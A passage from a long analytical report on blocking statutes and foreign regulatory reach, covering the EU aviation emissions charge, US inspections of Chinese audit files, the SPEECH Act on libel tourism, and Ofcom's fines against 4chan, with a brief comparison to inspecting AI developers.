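The Commission's official reason for the limit was to stop passengers from changing their routes, according to Clyde & Co's *EU-ETS* (2026). If the EU charged all departing flights, someone flying from Paris to Singapore could avoid much of the charge by changing planes in Istanbul, since only the first leg would count. The 5,000-kilometre limit exempts the direct flight but still covers the flight to Istanbul. But de Briant (2026), in *EU expands aviation carbon market as doubts grow over global emissions rules*, reported that the Commission had limited the plan to avoid another backlash from the United States and China. Aoife O'Leary, head of the campaign group Opportunity Green, told GreenAir News that the Commission had "given in to bullies".

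ICAO and the US Transportation Department objected to the plan, and the department told Reuters it would take "appropriate steps as needed". The European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026) says the plan would apply the ETS to all business jets flying into or out of Europe, regardless of distance. The 2012 act covers every operator of an American civil aircraft, so the Secretary could forbid operators of American business jets to take part.

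By 8 December the EU had not made a final decision. Parliament's environment committee had adopted its position on the whole ETS reform by 54 votes to 31, but Ireland, which was chairing the talks among the member states, had circulated a draft that dropped the extension to more flights, according to 24 Orë's *Presidenca irlandeze e BE-së propozon heqjen e zgjerimit të tregut të karbonit* (2026). Environment ministers were due to agree their position on 11 December. The aviation industry alliance Destination 2050 had warned that the wider scope would return automatically if the exemption lapsed.

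### Why the EU gave way

The United States got the exemption it wanted, which is more than most blocking states have achieved. The act alone cannot explain this, because it added nothing to b·B, the expected penalty at home for obeying, until a Secretary issued a ban. China's order had also been in force for nine months when the EU backed down, and China was holding up aircraft purchases.

The risk of retaliation probably mattered most. Airlines fly between countries under agreements that give rights to both sides, so if the EU had grounded American or Chinese airlines, their governments could have grounded European ones. That lowered x, the chance of market exclusion. Because so many governments objected together, the EU risked losing access on many of its long-haul routes at once. In March 2012 Airbus and several large European airlines warned their governments about the damage, so the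 EU also faced pressure from European companies.

Unlike the European companies that left Iran, the American airlines wanted the same outcome as their government and had already sued to get it. ICAO also gave the EU a way to retreat without admitting defeat, since the EU could present the pause as a contribution to the talks there.

The rival explanation for the pause is that the EU had wanted a global agreement all along. The Commission described the pause as a way to help the negotiations, and the 2008 directive had called for an international agreement. Annie Petsonk, a lawyer at the Environmental Defense Fund, argued in the group's *Disappointing, short-sighted Senate bill could jeopardize international action on aviation pollution* that the EU scheme was the "one lever that actually moved ICAO". On this view, the charge had served its purpose by November 2012, and the American act was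 unnecessary. By contrast, Owens Thomsen (2026), chief economist of the airlines' global association, IATA, writes in *Europe and the ETS* that governments were able to agree on CORSIA after Europe backed away.

Petsonk's account explains the first pause well. ICAO had achieved little in the fifteen years after Kyoto, and it acted once the EU began to charge. But the account does not explain why the EU let the October 2013 deadline pass without restarting the charge, or why its lawmakers rejected even a charge limited to European airspace. Nor does it easily explain why the 2026 plan exempted airline flights to the United States and China despite finding the global scheme inadequate. The concern about passengers changing planes partly explains the exemption, but the Commission knew about that problem in 2008 and included all flights anyway. The EU probably wanted a global agreement, and foreign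 pressure helps explain why it settled for one so much weaker than its own rule.

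## Keeping foreign inspectors out: Chinese audit files and US stock markets

The EU dropped its charge on foreign airlines when their home states resisted. During the same years, China refused to let American inspectors read the files of Chinese auditors, but China later gave way. The United States threatened to expel Chinese companies from its stock exchanges on a fixed timetable, then negotiated the terms of inspection with Beijing.

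After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Any firm that audits a US-listed company must register with the board and accept its inspections, wherever the firm is. The board inspects firms in more than 50 jurisdictions, according to PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022). An investor in New York cannot visit a factory in Shandong and has to rely on the auditor. Inspectors pick some of the firm's audits and read the working papers, which record what the auditors checked and what evidence they found, such as a bank's confirmation of a company's cash.

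Chinese law required companies to keep records of business in China inside the country, and laws on state secrets and national security further limited foreign access to them, as The Accountant explained. China had some reason for concern, because a state oil company's working papers can contain details of reserves and government contracts, and an internet company's can contain personal data. Under the *Lotus* rule, a foreign inspector also needs the host government's consent to work on its territory. Other governments gave that consent, and by 2022 only China and Hong Kong forbade the inspections, according to Treasury & Risk (2022).

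### The case against the audit firms

In May 2011 Deloitte's Chinese firm resigned as auditor of Longtop, a software company listed in New York, after discovering that its bank balances were false. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American stock markets, demanded the working papers. Deloitte replied that its staff could go to prison in China for handing them over. That July the SEC and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sent a delegation to China for talks on audit oversight, and the board's chairman said he believed both sides shared "a common objective" of protecting investors, the Journal of Accountancy reported.

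In December 2012 the SEC brought proceedings against the Chinese affiliates of five international audit networks, including the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). An SEC judge ruled in January 2014 that Chinese law did not excuse their failure to hand over documents, much as US courts had ruled on other foreign secrecy laws. He said the firms had shown "gall" by building large businesses on American listings while knowing they could not meet American demands for documents. He suspended the Big Four affiliates from SEC work for six months.

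The suspension never took effect. It would have left many Chinese companies, and some American companies with large Chinese operations, without an auditor. The firms appealed, and in February 2015 each of the four paid $500,000 and agreed to follow set procedures for future requests. By then the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC), the SEC's Chinese counterpart, had begun passing documents to the SEC.

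The settlement covered documents for particular fraud investigations. Routine inspections stayed blocked, although the PCAOB had signed a memorandum with the Chinese authorities in 2013 on sharing documents for its own investigations. In 2021 the PCAOB reported that Chinese authorities had persistently taken positions that "prevent the finalization of or performance under cooperative agreements", as quoted in Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Issues Report on China, Hong Kong Determinations* (2021).

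### Article 177 and the delisting act

China then put its refusal into law with Article 177 of its revised Securities Law, in force from 1 March 2020. The article forbids foreign regulators to investigate or collect evidence directly in China, and forbids anyone to give documents about securities business to people abroad without the consent of the CSRC and other relevant authorities.

A month later Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, admitted that employees had invented about $300 million of its sales. The scandal helped to carry the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act through Congress without serious opposition, and President Trump signed it on 18 December 2020. The act works in three steps:

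1. The PCAOB determines whether a position taken by foreign authorities prevents it from inspecting audit firms completely.
2. The SEC identifies the listed companies that use those firms and requires extra disclosures from them.
3. After three such years in a row, the SEC bans trading in the companies' shares in the United States.

The board made its first determination on 16 December 2021. It named 35 audit firms in mainland China and 28 in Hong Kong, including branches of all the Big Four, according to Linklaters' *SEC finalizes Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act rules*. With 2021 as the first of the three years, a trading ban could have begun in 2024. But the Senate had already passed a bill to cut the period to two years, which would have moved the earliest possible ban to 2023.

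The SEC's case had threatened audit firms that could not comply without breaking Chinese law. The 2020 act instead penalized Chinese companies for their government's conduct. Alibaba, for example, could not open its auditor's files to US inspectors, because Article 177 required Beijing's consent.

### The 2022 protocol

Chinese officials began helping with document requests in April 2022. On 12 August, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. On 26 August, the PCAOB signed a protocol with the CSRC and China's finance ministry.

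The board had set three conditions for complete access. It alone would choose the firms, audits and suspected violations to examine, without consulting the Chinese authorities. Its staff would see the working papers in full and could keep what they needed. They could also interview anyone involved in the audits.

The CSRC described the terms as reciprocal, with each side entitled to inspect audit firms in the other's territory. It said documents would go through the Chinese regulators, who would also take part in interviews. This arrangement let China consent under its own law without repealing the ban, and the United States got the papers it had asked for.

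The PCAOB then tested the agreement by sending more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks to inspect two firms, KPMG Huazhen on the mainland and PwC in Hong Kong. The staff inspected eight audits from categories that China had previously withheld, including audits of large state-owned companies. To check whether the authorities would let papers leave, the board asked for two batches of documents, one halfway through the fieldwork and one at the end. Both arrived on time. China had never before let audit records leave the mainland for inspection, according to the South China Morning Post's *US regulators complete inspection of US-listed Chinese firms’ audit records*.

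On 15 December 2022 the board found that it had complete access and withdrew its 2021 determinations. The decision lifted the threat of delisting from about 200 companies, according to Prentice, Xie and Heavey (2022), in *Chinese firms avert delisting as U.S. audit watchdog gets full inspection access*. That same month, Congress strengthened the threat of future delistings by shortening the timetable to two years.

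### What inspectors found, and whether access has lasted

The first inspection reports came out in May 2023. Inspectors concluded that the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion in seven of the eight audits (all four at KPMG Huazhen and three of four at PwC Hong Kong). The PCAOB had said earlier that such numbers were normal for a first inspection in a new country. The PCAOB picks audits partly for their risk, so the sample is weak evidence about Chinese audits in general.

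In November 2023 the board fined three Chinese firms and four individuals a total of $7.9 million. PwC's mainland and Hong Kong firms paid $7 million of this because staff had shared answers to internal training tests. Erica Williams, then the board's chair, wrote in *Chair Williams Statement on the PCAOB’s Enforcement Orders Against China-Based Firms* that the two PwC cases were "a direct result" of what inspectors had learned in 2022. In July 2025 the board permanently barred a Hong Kong firm that had audited Luckin Coffee, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025).

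American officials have since become more suspicious. In February 2026 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, told senators that the PCAOB's new members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement, Roland (2026) reported in *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*. In October the board's new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, watched inspectors at work in Shanghai and met senior officials in Beijing. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) described the trip as the first to mainland China by a head of the board in the four years since the agreement took effect.

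The threat of a ban from US stock markets may be getting weaker. According to Wu (2026), in *Why do mainland Chinese firms refuse to give up on Wall Street*, fewer Chinese companies made their US stock market debut in the first half of 2026 than in any comparable period on record, although many others were still applying. If Chinese companies come to prefer Hong Kong, a US ban will matter less to Beijing.

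### China's general blocking laws

While it negotiated over audits, China was building a much broader set of blocking laws.

| Law | In force | Effect on foreign demands | First notable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce ministry's blocking rules | January 2021 | The ministry can forbid compliance with a foreign law that restricts trade with third countries | May 2026, US sanctions on refineries |
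| Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law | June 2021 | Visa bans and asset freezes, and a right to sue anyone who carries out discriminatory foreign measures | July 2021, sanctions on a former US commerce secretary |
| Data Security Law, Article 36 | September 2021 | No data stored in China may go to foreign courts or law enforcement without approval | 2024, Nuctech's refusal |
| Personal Information Protection Law, Article 41 | November 2021 | The same rule for personal information | None well known |
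| State Council Decree 835 | April 2026 | The justice ministry can declare a foreign measure unlawful, after which nobody may help to carry it out | May 2026, EU investigation of Nuctech |

The two data laws matter most for inspections because they apply automatically, without a ministry order. A company that breaks Article 36 risks a fine of up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) and the loss of its business licence. Under the personal information law, the fine can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's revenue. Both limits are well above France's maximum of €90,000.

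China copied much of the EU's regulation in its 2021 blocking rules, including the reporting duty, the exemptions and the right to sue. The first order under the rules, against American sanctions on the five refineries, binds even foreign companies' Chinese subsidiaries and foreigners in China, according to Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026). Regulations of March 2025 expanded the countermeasures available under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law to include seizing intellectual property and banning data transfers, according to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026).

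Decree 835 went further, and China has used it against foreign investigators. The EU's Foreign Subsidies Regulation lets the European Commission investigate whether foreign government money gives a company an unfair advantage in Europe. In April 2024 its officials made unannounced visits to the Polish and Dutch offices of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, and asked for data held on servers in China, including employees' emails. China Daily reports that Nuctech refused, citing the Data Security Law. EU judges declined to suspend the Commission's demands in August 2024 and again, on appeal, in March 2025.

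Both sides had a territorial argument. The Commission had asked Nuctech's European companies for their own staff's emails, according to *China's Countering Improper Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulation Blocked EU's Extraterritorial Data Acquisition*. China replied that the data was in China. It also called the demands broad and unnecessary and accused the EU of applying the regulation selectively to Chinese companies, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FSR and Nuctech*. On 15 May 2026, China's justice ministry declared the Commission's cross-border requests unlawful and forbade anyone to help carry them out.

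It made a similar announcement on 19 August about the EU's investigation of the online retailer JD.com, which wanted to buy the German electronics chain Ceconomy. CMS's *State Council Decree 835* points out that China did not dispute the EU's right to review the takeover. It objected to requests for extensive information about business inside China. The announcement did not specify which requests were unacceptable, so a supplier or bank that answers the Commission could break Chinese law without knowing it. Foreign companies that help can be put on a new "Malicious Entity List" and face frozen assets, trade bans and limits on data transfers. A Chinese company can apply for an exemption, but no published case shows how the ministry would decide.

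Lawyers disagree about whether the ministry has issued a prohibition order. Squire Patton Boggs' *China's first prohibition order targets the EU Foreign Subsidies Regulation* argues that the Nuctech measure is aimed mainly at third parties whose cooperation the Commission needs. CMS treats both announcements as general declarations and reports that China has not yet issued a formal prohibition order, which would name particular organisations and carry heavier penalties.

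On 30 November 2026 three US agencies warned American companies that six Chinese decrees had raised their legal risks in China (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Warn China Decrees Raise Legal Risks for American Firms*, 2026). China's commerce ministry replied that the measures were defensive, drew on other countries' legislation and targeted no particular state (Xinhua, *Chinese commerce ministry firmly opposes U.S. business advisory on China*, 2026). Its point about foreign legislation is fair, since Europe adopted most of these tools first.

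### Why the threat worked

China refused US inspections of audit files for more than a decade, then agreed to them 20 months after the delisting act became law. The timing is good evidence that the act mattered, and Williams credited the act with making the later fines possible.

In the model above, an audit firm that handed over its papers faced a large expected penalty at home, b·B, which American fines could not outweigh. The act instead raised x, the chance of market exclusion, to near certainty after a known date, and spread the loss across 200 companies at once. Beijing could avoid that loss by consenting to inspections, which would also reduce b·B to zero. Delay no longer favoured China because the timetable was fixed, and the PCAOB could use its annual determination to lift the threat quickly once inspectors had access.

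China also had its own reasons to settle. Its technology shares had collapsed, its economy was slowing, and its leaders still wanted private companies to raise money abroad. The departure of the five state-owned companies left fewer sensitive files at stake. The threat might have failed if China had cared more about secrecy or less about access to American capital.

The Nuctech dispute had none of these features. The Commission threatened one company with fines and restrictions, set no date after which other Chinese companies would suffer, and had no agreed channel for collecting evidence through the Chinese authorities. Article 36 allows China to approve data transfers to Europe, just as Article 177 allowed it to approve transfers of audit papers, but China had less to lose by refusing.

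### Audit papers and AI models

A government that wanted to inspect a foreign AI developer might ask for the model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it behaves. It might also ask for the training records, which would show what data the developer used, what tests it ran and what it did about the results.

Inspectors of AI models would find it much harder to obtain the PCAOB's right to keep what it needed, because an audit file describes one company's past accounts, while a copy of a model's weights is the product itself, and anyone with enough computers can run it. Inspectors could test a model on the developer's own machines, but they would then have to make sure that it was the same model the public uses. These problems don't arise for developers such as DeepSeek that publish their weights, because a foreign regulator can download the model and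 test it without asking China.

Training records are closer to audit papers, and Article 36 already covers training records stored in China, but it is harder to check that they are complete. Every audit file belongs to a published audit opinion, so inspectors know which files should exist. Outsiders don't know how many training runs a developer has carried out or which tests it has abandoned. The PCAOB also had an established inspection method when it went to Hong Kong, while AI inspectors would first have to agree on one.

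Reciprocal inspections would also be harder for the United States to accept in AI. Giving China the right to inspect American auditors was a small concession, because almost no American companies list in mainland China. If the United States demanded entry to Chinese AI laboratories on the same terms, it would have to admit Chinese inspectors to its own.

Market exclusion also protects the public less well from dangerous AI than from false accounts. Few Americans can lose money on a company's false accounts once it leaves the New York exchanges, so the state-owned companies that left rather than stay exposed to American rules largely removed the risk to American investors. A dangerous AI model can still harm people in a country that has banned it, through an attack launched from elsewhere or a copy that users download. If the model's developer left the market, the developer's training records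 would be out of regulators' reach, and the risk could remain.

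## Refusing to enforce foreign judgments: the US law on libel tourism

Other countries passed most blocking statutes in response to American courts and regulators. In 2010 the US Congress passed its own, which bars American courts from enforcing most foreign libel judgments. The penal rule, under which courts refuse to enforce foreign penalties, does not protect writers from these judgments because libel damages compensate an injured person.

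Defamation means harming someone's reputation with a false statement, and libel is defamation in writing. Libel cases are easier to win in England than in the United States. An English claimant must show that the defendant published a damaging statement about them, and the defendant must then prove that it was true. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), an American public official has had to prove that the writer knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Supreme Court later extended this rule to all public figures, and even a private person must show that the writer was at fault. Critics use the term "libel tourism" for suing in a country with claimant-friendly law but little connection to the dispute.

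### A New York author and 23 copies

In 2003 a Chicago publisher released *Funding Evil*, in which the New York author Rachel Ehrenfeld accused the Saudi banker Khalid bin Mahfouz and his family of financing al-Qaeda. Buyers in Britain ordered 23 copies online, and the ABC News website carried the first chapter. Bin Mahfouz and two of his sons denied the accusation and sued in London. Ciparick, a judge on New York's highest court, later explained that Ehrenfeld did not defend the case because of the cost, the English rules and her objection to being sued in England.

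The family's connection to England was stronger than the 23 copies suggest. *Bin Mahfouz & Ors v Ehrenfeld & Anor* (Eady, 2005) records that they owned five homes in Britain, that the sons had until recently owned an oil company based in London, and that banks had become reluctant to lend to it because of such allegations. The family gave evidence against the allegations rather than relying on the English presumption that a damaging statement is false. Their lawyers also had a letter from a journalist whom Ehrenfeld had cited, admitting that his statement was untrue, but the new edition of the book still cited him.

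Eady declared the allegations false, ordered an apology and barred Ehrenfeld from repeating them in England and Wales. He awarded each of the three men £10,000 in damages, the most their fast-track procedure allowed, and £30,000 towards their costs. The Congressional Research Service's *The SPEECH Act* (2010) put the damages at more than $200,000, but the three awards of £10,000 were then worth less than $60,000 in total.

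One day after losing by default in London, Ehrenfeld had already asked a federal court in New York to declare the English judgment unenforceable there. The court dismissed her suit because it had no jurisdiction over bin Mahfouz. An appeals court asked him to promise not to collect on the judgment in the United States, and he declined. The appeals court then asked New York's highest court whether state law gave judges jurisdiction over him.

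In December 2007 the New York Court of Appeals ruled that the state's courts had no jurisdiction over bin Mahfouz. They could hear a case against an outsider who "transacts any business" in the state, but he had only sent Ehrenfeld letters and court papers that English procedure required. She argued that the threat of enforcement had led her to hold back articles and had made publishers wary of her work. Judge Ciparick wrote that these effects came from an English remedy, not from bin Mahfouz using New York's laws. He could therefore keep the judgment as a threat without having to defend it before an American judge.

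### Earlier refusals

If bin Mahfouz had tried to collect, he would probably have lost. In 1990 India Abroad, a New York news agency, sent Indian newspapers a story linking Ajitabh Bachchan to an arms scandal. Copies reached Britain, where Bachchan sued and won damages. A New York judge refused to enforce the award in 1992, because the English court had not required Bachchan to prove that the story was false or that the agency was at fault. The judge held that the constitution required him to refuse, although the state's statute on foreign judgments left such cases to a judge's discretion. In *Bachchan v. India Abroad Publications Inc*, an article on the case, Heinrichs (1993) objected that the ruling made every English libel judgment unenforceable in New York, including those that might not offend the state's policy.

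The next case, which did not involve libel tourism, began in 1984, when Vladimir Telnikoff, an English citizen born in Leningrad, wrote in London's *Daily Telegraph* that the BBC's Russian service employed too few ethnic Russians. Vladimir Matusevitch, another Soviet émigré, replied in a published letter that Telnikoff wanted to replace professional tests with "a blood test". Two English courts treated the letter as fair comment, but the House of Lords ruled that a jury must judge the letter without reading the article it answered. The jury awarded Telnikoff £240,000. By the time he tried to collect, Matusevitch lived in Maryland.

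Telnikoff won a libel award in his own country, England, over a letter in an English newspaper. A US federal court refused to enforce the award in 1995, and in 1997 Maryland's highest court agreed, in Eldridge's opinion in *Telnikoff v. Matusevitch*, that recognizing it would be repugnant to the state's public policy. The American courts objected to English libel law itself, so it did not matter that England was a natural place to sue.

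In 2008, New York's legislature responded to Ehrenfeld's defeat with the Libel Terrorism Protection Act. It barred the state's courts from enforcing foreign defamation judgments unless the foreign law protected speech at least as well as American law. It also gave them authority over anyone who won such a judgment against a New York resident, which they had lacked in Ehrenfeld's case. Illinois, Florida and California passed similar laws, but a judgment refused in one state might still be enforceable in another where the writer had property.

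### The SPEECH Act clause by clause

The U.S. *Securing the Protection of our Enduring and Established Constitutional Heritage Act* (2010), known as the SPEECH Act, set a single national rule. It bars state and federal courts from enforcing a foreign defamation judgment unless the person trying to collect can satisfy the act's tests.

The first test concerns free speech. The claimant must show either that the law the foreign court applied protected speech at least as well as the First Amendment and the law of the state where the American court sits, or that an American court applying the First Amendment and that state's law would also have found the writer liable.

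Under the second test, the foreign court's authority over the writer must meet the standards that the US Constitution sets for American courts. These require a real connection between the defendant and the place, and 23 copies ordered online might well not be enough. A writer who defends the case abroad can still challenge the foreign court's authority at home, because under the act, appearing in that court does not waive any objection.

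The third test protects websites. Section 230 of the Communications Act, added in 1996, generally shields them from liability for what their users post. A US court can enforce a foreign defamation judgment against a website only if the judgment would be consistent with that protection had the user posted the material in the United States.

An American who has lost a foreign defamation case can also sue first, asking a federal court to declare the judgment unenforceable, but then bears the burden of proof. A federal court can hear such a suit only if there is an "actual controversy", and Congress stated its opinion that a foreign defamation judgment is one.

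Under the last clause, a writer who defeats an enforcement attempt on any of the three grounds normally recovers reasonable lawyers' fees from the claimant. The act gives no such right to a claimant who succeeds.

Congress rejected a stronger version that would have let American writers countersue people who had sued them abroad. The House Judiciary Committee thought this too aggressive towards other countries, and the provision might have exceeded the constitutional limits on courts' authority over foreigners. The act lets Americans serve court papers on a foreign claimant wherever in the United States that person lives, does business or has an agent. A claimant who avoids the United States entirely, as bin Mahfouz did, might still be beyond the reach of American courts without a state law like New York's.

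### Trout Point Lodge v. Handshoe

The first appeals ruling on the act came in 2013, in a case involving Doug Handshoe, who ran a blog in Mississippi about corruption on the Gulf Coast. One of its main subjects was Aaron Broussard, a Louisiana politician who later pleaded guilty to bribery and theft. Broussard owned property in Nova Scotia near Trout Point Lodge, a hotel run by Vaughn Perret and Charles Leary. A New Orleans newspaper reported that he had a stake in the hotel, then withdrew the claim after the owners complained. Handshoe kept alleging a connection, and mixed his allegations with homophobic abuse.

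The owners and their hotel sued in Nova Scotia. Handshoe did not appear, so the court treated him as having admitted their claims. It awarded the hotel 75,000 Canadian dollars and each owner 175,000. It also ordered Handshoe never to publish anything that mentioned them. In March 2012, the owners and the hotel tried to enforce the money judgment in Mississippi, but not the ban.

Elrod (2013), in *Trout Point Lodge, Limited v. Handshoe*, found the first route easy to close. Canadian law, like English law, presumes that a damaging statement is false. The second route took more work, because the court had to imagine the same case before a Mississippi judge. Elrod gave three reasons why the owners would not have won there by default:

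1. Their claim complained of "true and false innuendo" and did not make clear which statements were false.
2. Much of what they complained about was insult or opinion, which is not libel in Mississippi.
3. Where they did call a statement false, they gave no facts to contradict it, and an American court does not accept a bare legal conclusion as admitted.

The Canadian judge had called some of the statements "erroneous", but only after judgment, when assessing damages. Elrod doubted that a foreign court's findings mattered under the act, and thought these findings were too vague in any case.

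The owners might have won with better pleadings, since the newspaper had withdrawn the claim about Broussard. But they had prepared their case under Canadian law, which did not require them to prove falsity. A foreign claimant who expects to collect in the United States now has to prove a case abroad that would satisfy American law, including facts that the foreign court does not require.

The right to sue first has proved less dependable. One of the hotel's owners won another Nova Scotia judgment in 2014, and Handshoe asked a federal court in Mississippi to declare it unenforceable. The court dismissed the request in 2017 because nobody had tried to enforce the judgment in the United States. Folkman criticised the decision for ignoring the clause that allows such suits, but accepted that the constitution might require a more concrete dispute. If other courts follow the decision, an American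 in Ehrenfeld's position will again have to wait until the claimant tries to enforce the judgment.

### What lies outside the act

The act covers only defamation and has no effect outside American courts. Goldman (2010), in *New Anti-Libel Tourism Act (HR 2765) Extends 47 USC 230*, expected it to stop claimants from searching the world for a friendly court. That holds for claimants who need to collect from American assets. In 2007 Cambridge University Press pulped *Alms for Jihad*, by two American scholars, after a complaint from bin Mahfouz. The scholars stood by their book, but no American law could have protected their publisher in England.

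Two disputes over other kinds of speech show that an American ruling can do little for a company with business abroad. In 2000, the court in the French case over Nazi memorabilia set Yahoo's penalty at 100,000 francs a day. Yahoo stopped allowing most such items on its auctions in January 2001, though it denied that the French order was the reason. It also sued the French campaign groups in California, where a federal judge declared the orders unenforceable.

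The groups appealed. In 2006 most of the eleven appeal judges held that California could hear a case against them, because its law, unlike New York's, gives its courts as much authority over outsiders as the constitution allows. But a majority of six voted to dismiss Yahoo's case. Three of them thought the court had no authority over the groups, and the other three thought the dispute was not ready for decision, partly because Yahoo had changed its policy. Meanwhile a French court had tried Yahoo's former chief executive, Timothy Koogle, on criminal charges over the auctions and acquitted him.

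Google's dispute began when a former distributor of Equustek, a Canadian maker of industrial networking equipment, sold copies of the company's products online and ignored court orders to stop. Google removed hundreds of the distributor's pages, but only from its Canadian site. A court in British Columbia ordered it to remove the distributor's websites from search results worldwide, and in June 2017 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the order by seven votes to two. The Supreme Court added that Google could ask for the order to be changed if it had evidence that obeying would break another country's law.

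Google went to a federal court in California, which ruled in 2017 that section 230 made the Canadian order unenforceable in the United States. Equustek did not take part. In 2018 Google asked the Canadian court to lift or narrow its order. The judge refused, because the American ruling freed Google from having to remove the websites in the United States but did not forbid it to remove them. The SPEECH Act contains only a rule of non-recognition, which could not have created the conflict of laws that the Canadian judges had asked about, whereas a statute that forbade compliance would have.

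### How much the act changed

There seem to have been few libel tourism cases for the law to stop. Research for a working group on libel, set up by Britain's justice ministry, found no significant number of foreign litigants in High Court claims from 2009. Campaigners answered that the main problem was threats that silenced writers before anyone sued, which the count missed. The case of *Alms for Jihad* supports them, because the publisher gave in without a trial. But bin Mahfouz's English cases also included suits against British publishers, who had no claim to American standards.

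Even before 2010, few people tried to enforce foreign libel judgments in American courts, and judges generally refused to enforce them, according to the Congressional Research Service. The chance of collection, f in the cost model, was already low for a writer with assets only in the United States. The act made refusal nearly certain and required claimants who lose to pay the writer's legal fees. That matters to an author who can't afford a court case to find out whether a judgment can be enforced against her. Courts have issued few rulings under the act since. This may mean the act discourages claimants, or only that few would have tried to enforce judgments anyway.

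Supporters of the GRANITE Act, the proposed shield against foreign speech regulators, treat the SPEECH Act as proof that the approach works. They credit it with pushing England to reform its defamation law, though Allaire notes that this credit is contested. England's Defamation Act 2013 requires a claimant to show serious harm to reputation. It also directly addresses the American complaint by barring a court from hearing a case against, say, an American defendant unless England is "clearly the most appropriate place" to sue.

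American pressure reached Parliament. In February 2010, six months before the SPEECH Act became law, a House of Commons committee responded to bills in Congress by calling it "more than an embarrassment to our system" that American legislators felt they had to protect free speech from British courts. By then a British campaign was also under way, prompted largely by the science writer Simon Singh, whom an association of chiropractors had sued over a newspaper article. All three main parties promised libel reform before the May 2010 election. Both sides in Singh's case were British, so the American laws cannot explain that part of the campaign. They probably helped get the rule on foreign defendants into the 2013 act, but the rest of the act would very likely have passed without them.

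Under the 2013 act, an English defendant must still prove that a damaging statement is true, so a judgment would normally not be enforceable through the SPEECH Act's first route, for the same reason that Bachchan's award failed in 1992.

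## Shielding websites from foreign online safety regulators

The SPEECH Act covers only defamation judgments from foreign courts. Since 2025, British officials have emailed American websites to demand documents and have fined companies that do not reply, without going to court first. Members of Congress and of several state legislatures have responded with bills for new blocking statutes, and the Trump administration has responded with tariff threats and visa bans. A dispute involving 4chan, an American message board where people post anonymously, prompted the bills.

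### Ofcom's case against 4chan

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires websites that carry users' posts to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, such as images of child sexual abuse. Sites that carry pornography must check visitors' ages. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces these duties and can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The act applies to a foreign site if the site has a significant number of British users, targets the British market, or can be used in Britain and poses a material risk of significant harm to people there. The duties on illegal content took effect in March 2025.

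Ofcom decided that 4chan was covered based on the site's own sales material for advertisers. According to the court opinion excerpted by Reason, 4chan claimed more than 20 million visitors a month, with over 7% of them, or about 1.4 million people, in Britain, its second-largest audience after the United States. The company replied that it had no staff or equipment outside the United States and that American law protected what it published.

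On 14 April 2025 Ofcom sent 4chan a notice demanding its written assessment of the risk of illegal content. A second demand followed on 16 June. Ofcom emailed its *Final legal notice requiring the provision of specified information under Section 100* (2025), copying in the site's addresses for advertising, press and business enquiries. Ignoring such a notice is a crime in Britain, and 4chan alleges that Ofcom's letter mentioned up to two years in prison. Ofcom proposed a fine in August, and on 13 October it fined 4chan £20,000, plus £100 a day for up to 60 days. Ofcom confirmed in *Freedom of Information request* (2026), a reply dated 2 March, that the daily penalty had reached its limit of £6,000.

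In March 2026 Ofcom fined 4chan a further £520,000. Preston Byrne, 4chan's lawyer, describes this as punishment for refusing to identify its users and refusing to pay the first fine. Ofcom gave other grounds: £450,000 for having no age checks, £50,000 for failing to assess the risk of illegal content, and £20,000 for failing to explain in its terms of service how it protects users from such content. 4chan has paid nothing. Byrne estimates that Ofcom's staff spent about 2,800 hours on the case, while he spent about half an hour on the four emails he sent in reply.

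Katten's *Dear Ofcom your case is legally void* explains 4chan's argument that the notices had no legal force in the United States because Ofcom emailed them instead of using the two countries' treaty on legal assistance. 4chan also argued that the Online Safety Act violated its constitutional rights, including free speech. The treaty argument is weaker than it sounds because the treaty deals with criminal matters, and a regulator asking for a risk assessment has not opened a criminal case, although Ofcom's warning about prison makes that distinction less clear. American courts and agencies have also long demanded documents from companies abroad, as in the uranium and Chinese audit cases.

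### The lawsuit in Washington

On 27 August 2025, 4chan sued Ofcom in the federal court in Washington, together with the company behind Kiwi Farms, another American forum that Ofcom had written to. Ofcom asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that sovereign immunity protected it.

Byrne finds it absurd that Ofcom presents itself in Britain as independent of the government and in Washington as part of the British state. But Ofcom could be both, because American immunity law covers a foreign government's agencies even when they are separate legal bodies. Judge Rudolph Contreras agreed that the immunity law protected Ofcom and dismissed the suit in mid-September 2026. He wrote that the companies had tried to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield ..." He did not decide whether Ofcom had violated anybody's rights. Congress could let Americans sue foreign regulators,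 within constitutional limits, but had chosen not to.

*Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026) quotes Contreras on what would happen if Ofcom tried to collect its fines. Contreras reasoned that because the companies had no assets abroad, Ofcom would probably have to ask an American court for help, and the companies could defend themselves there. American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the Constitution, and he cited the 1995 refusal in Telnikoff's libel case. He added that the penal rule might protect the companies even if the fines were constitutional.

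These remarks do not bind other judges, because the case was decided on immunity and, according to Byrne, neither side had raised the penal rule. But they match what a federal appeals court said about Yahoo's French penalty in 2006, and a lawyer advising Ofcom would have expected them. After the ruling, as before the suit, Ofcom could not be sued in Washington and could not collect money from 4chan.

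### Did 193 companies give in?

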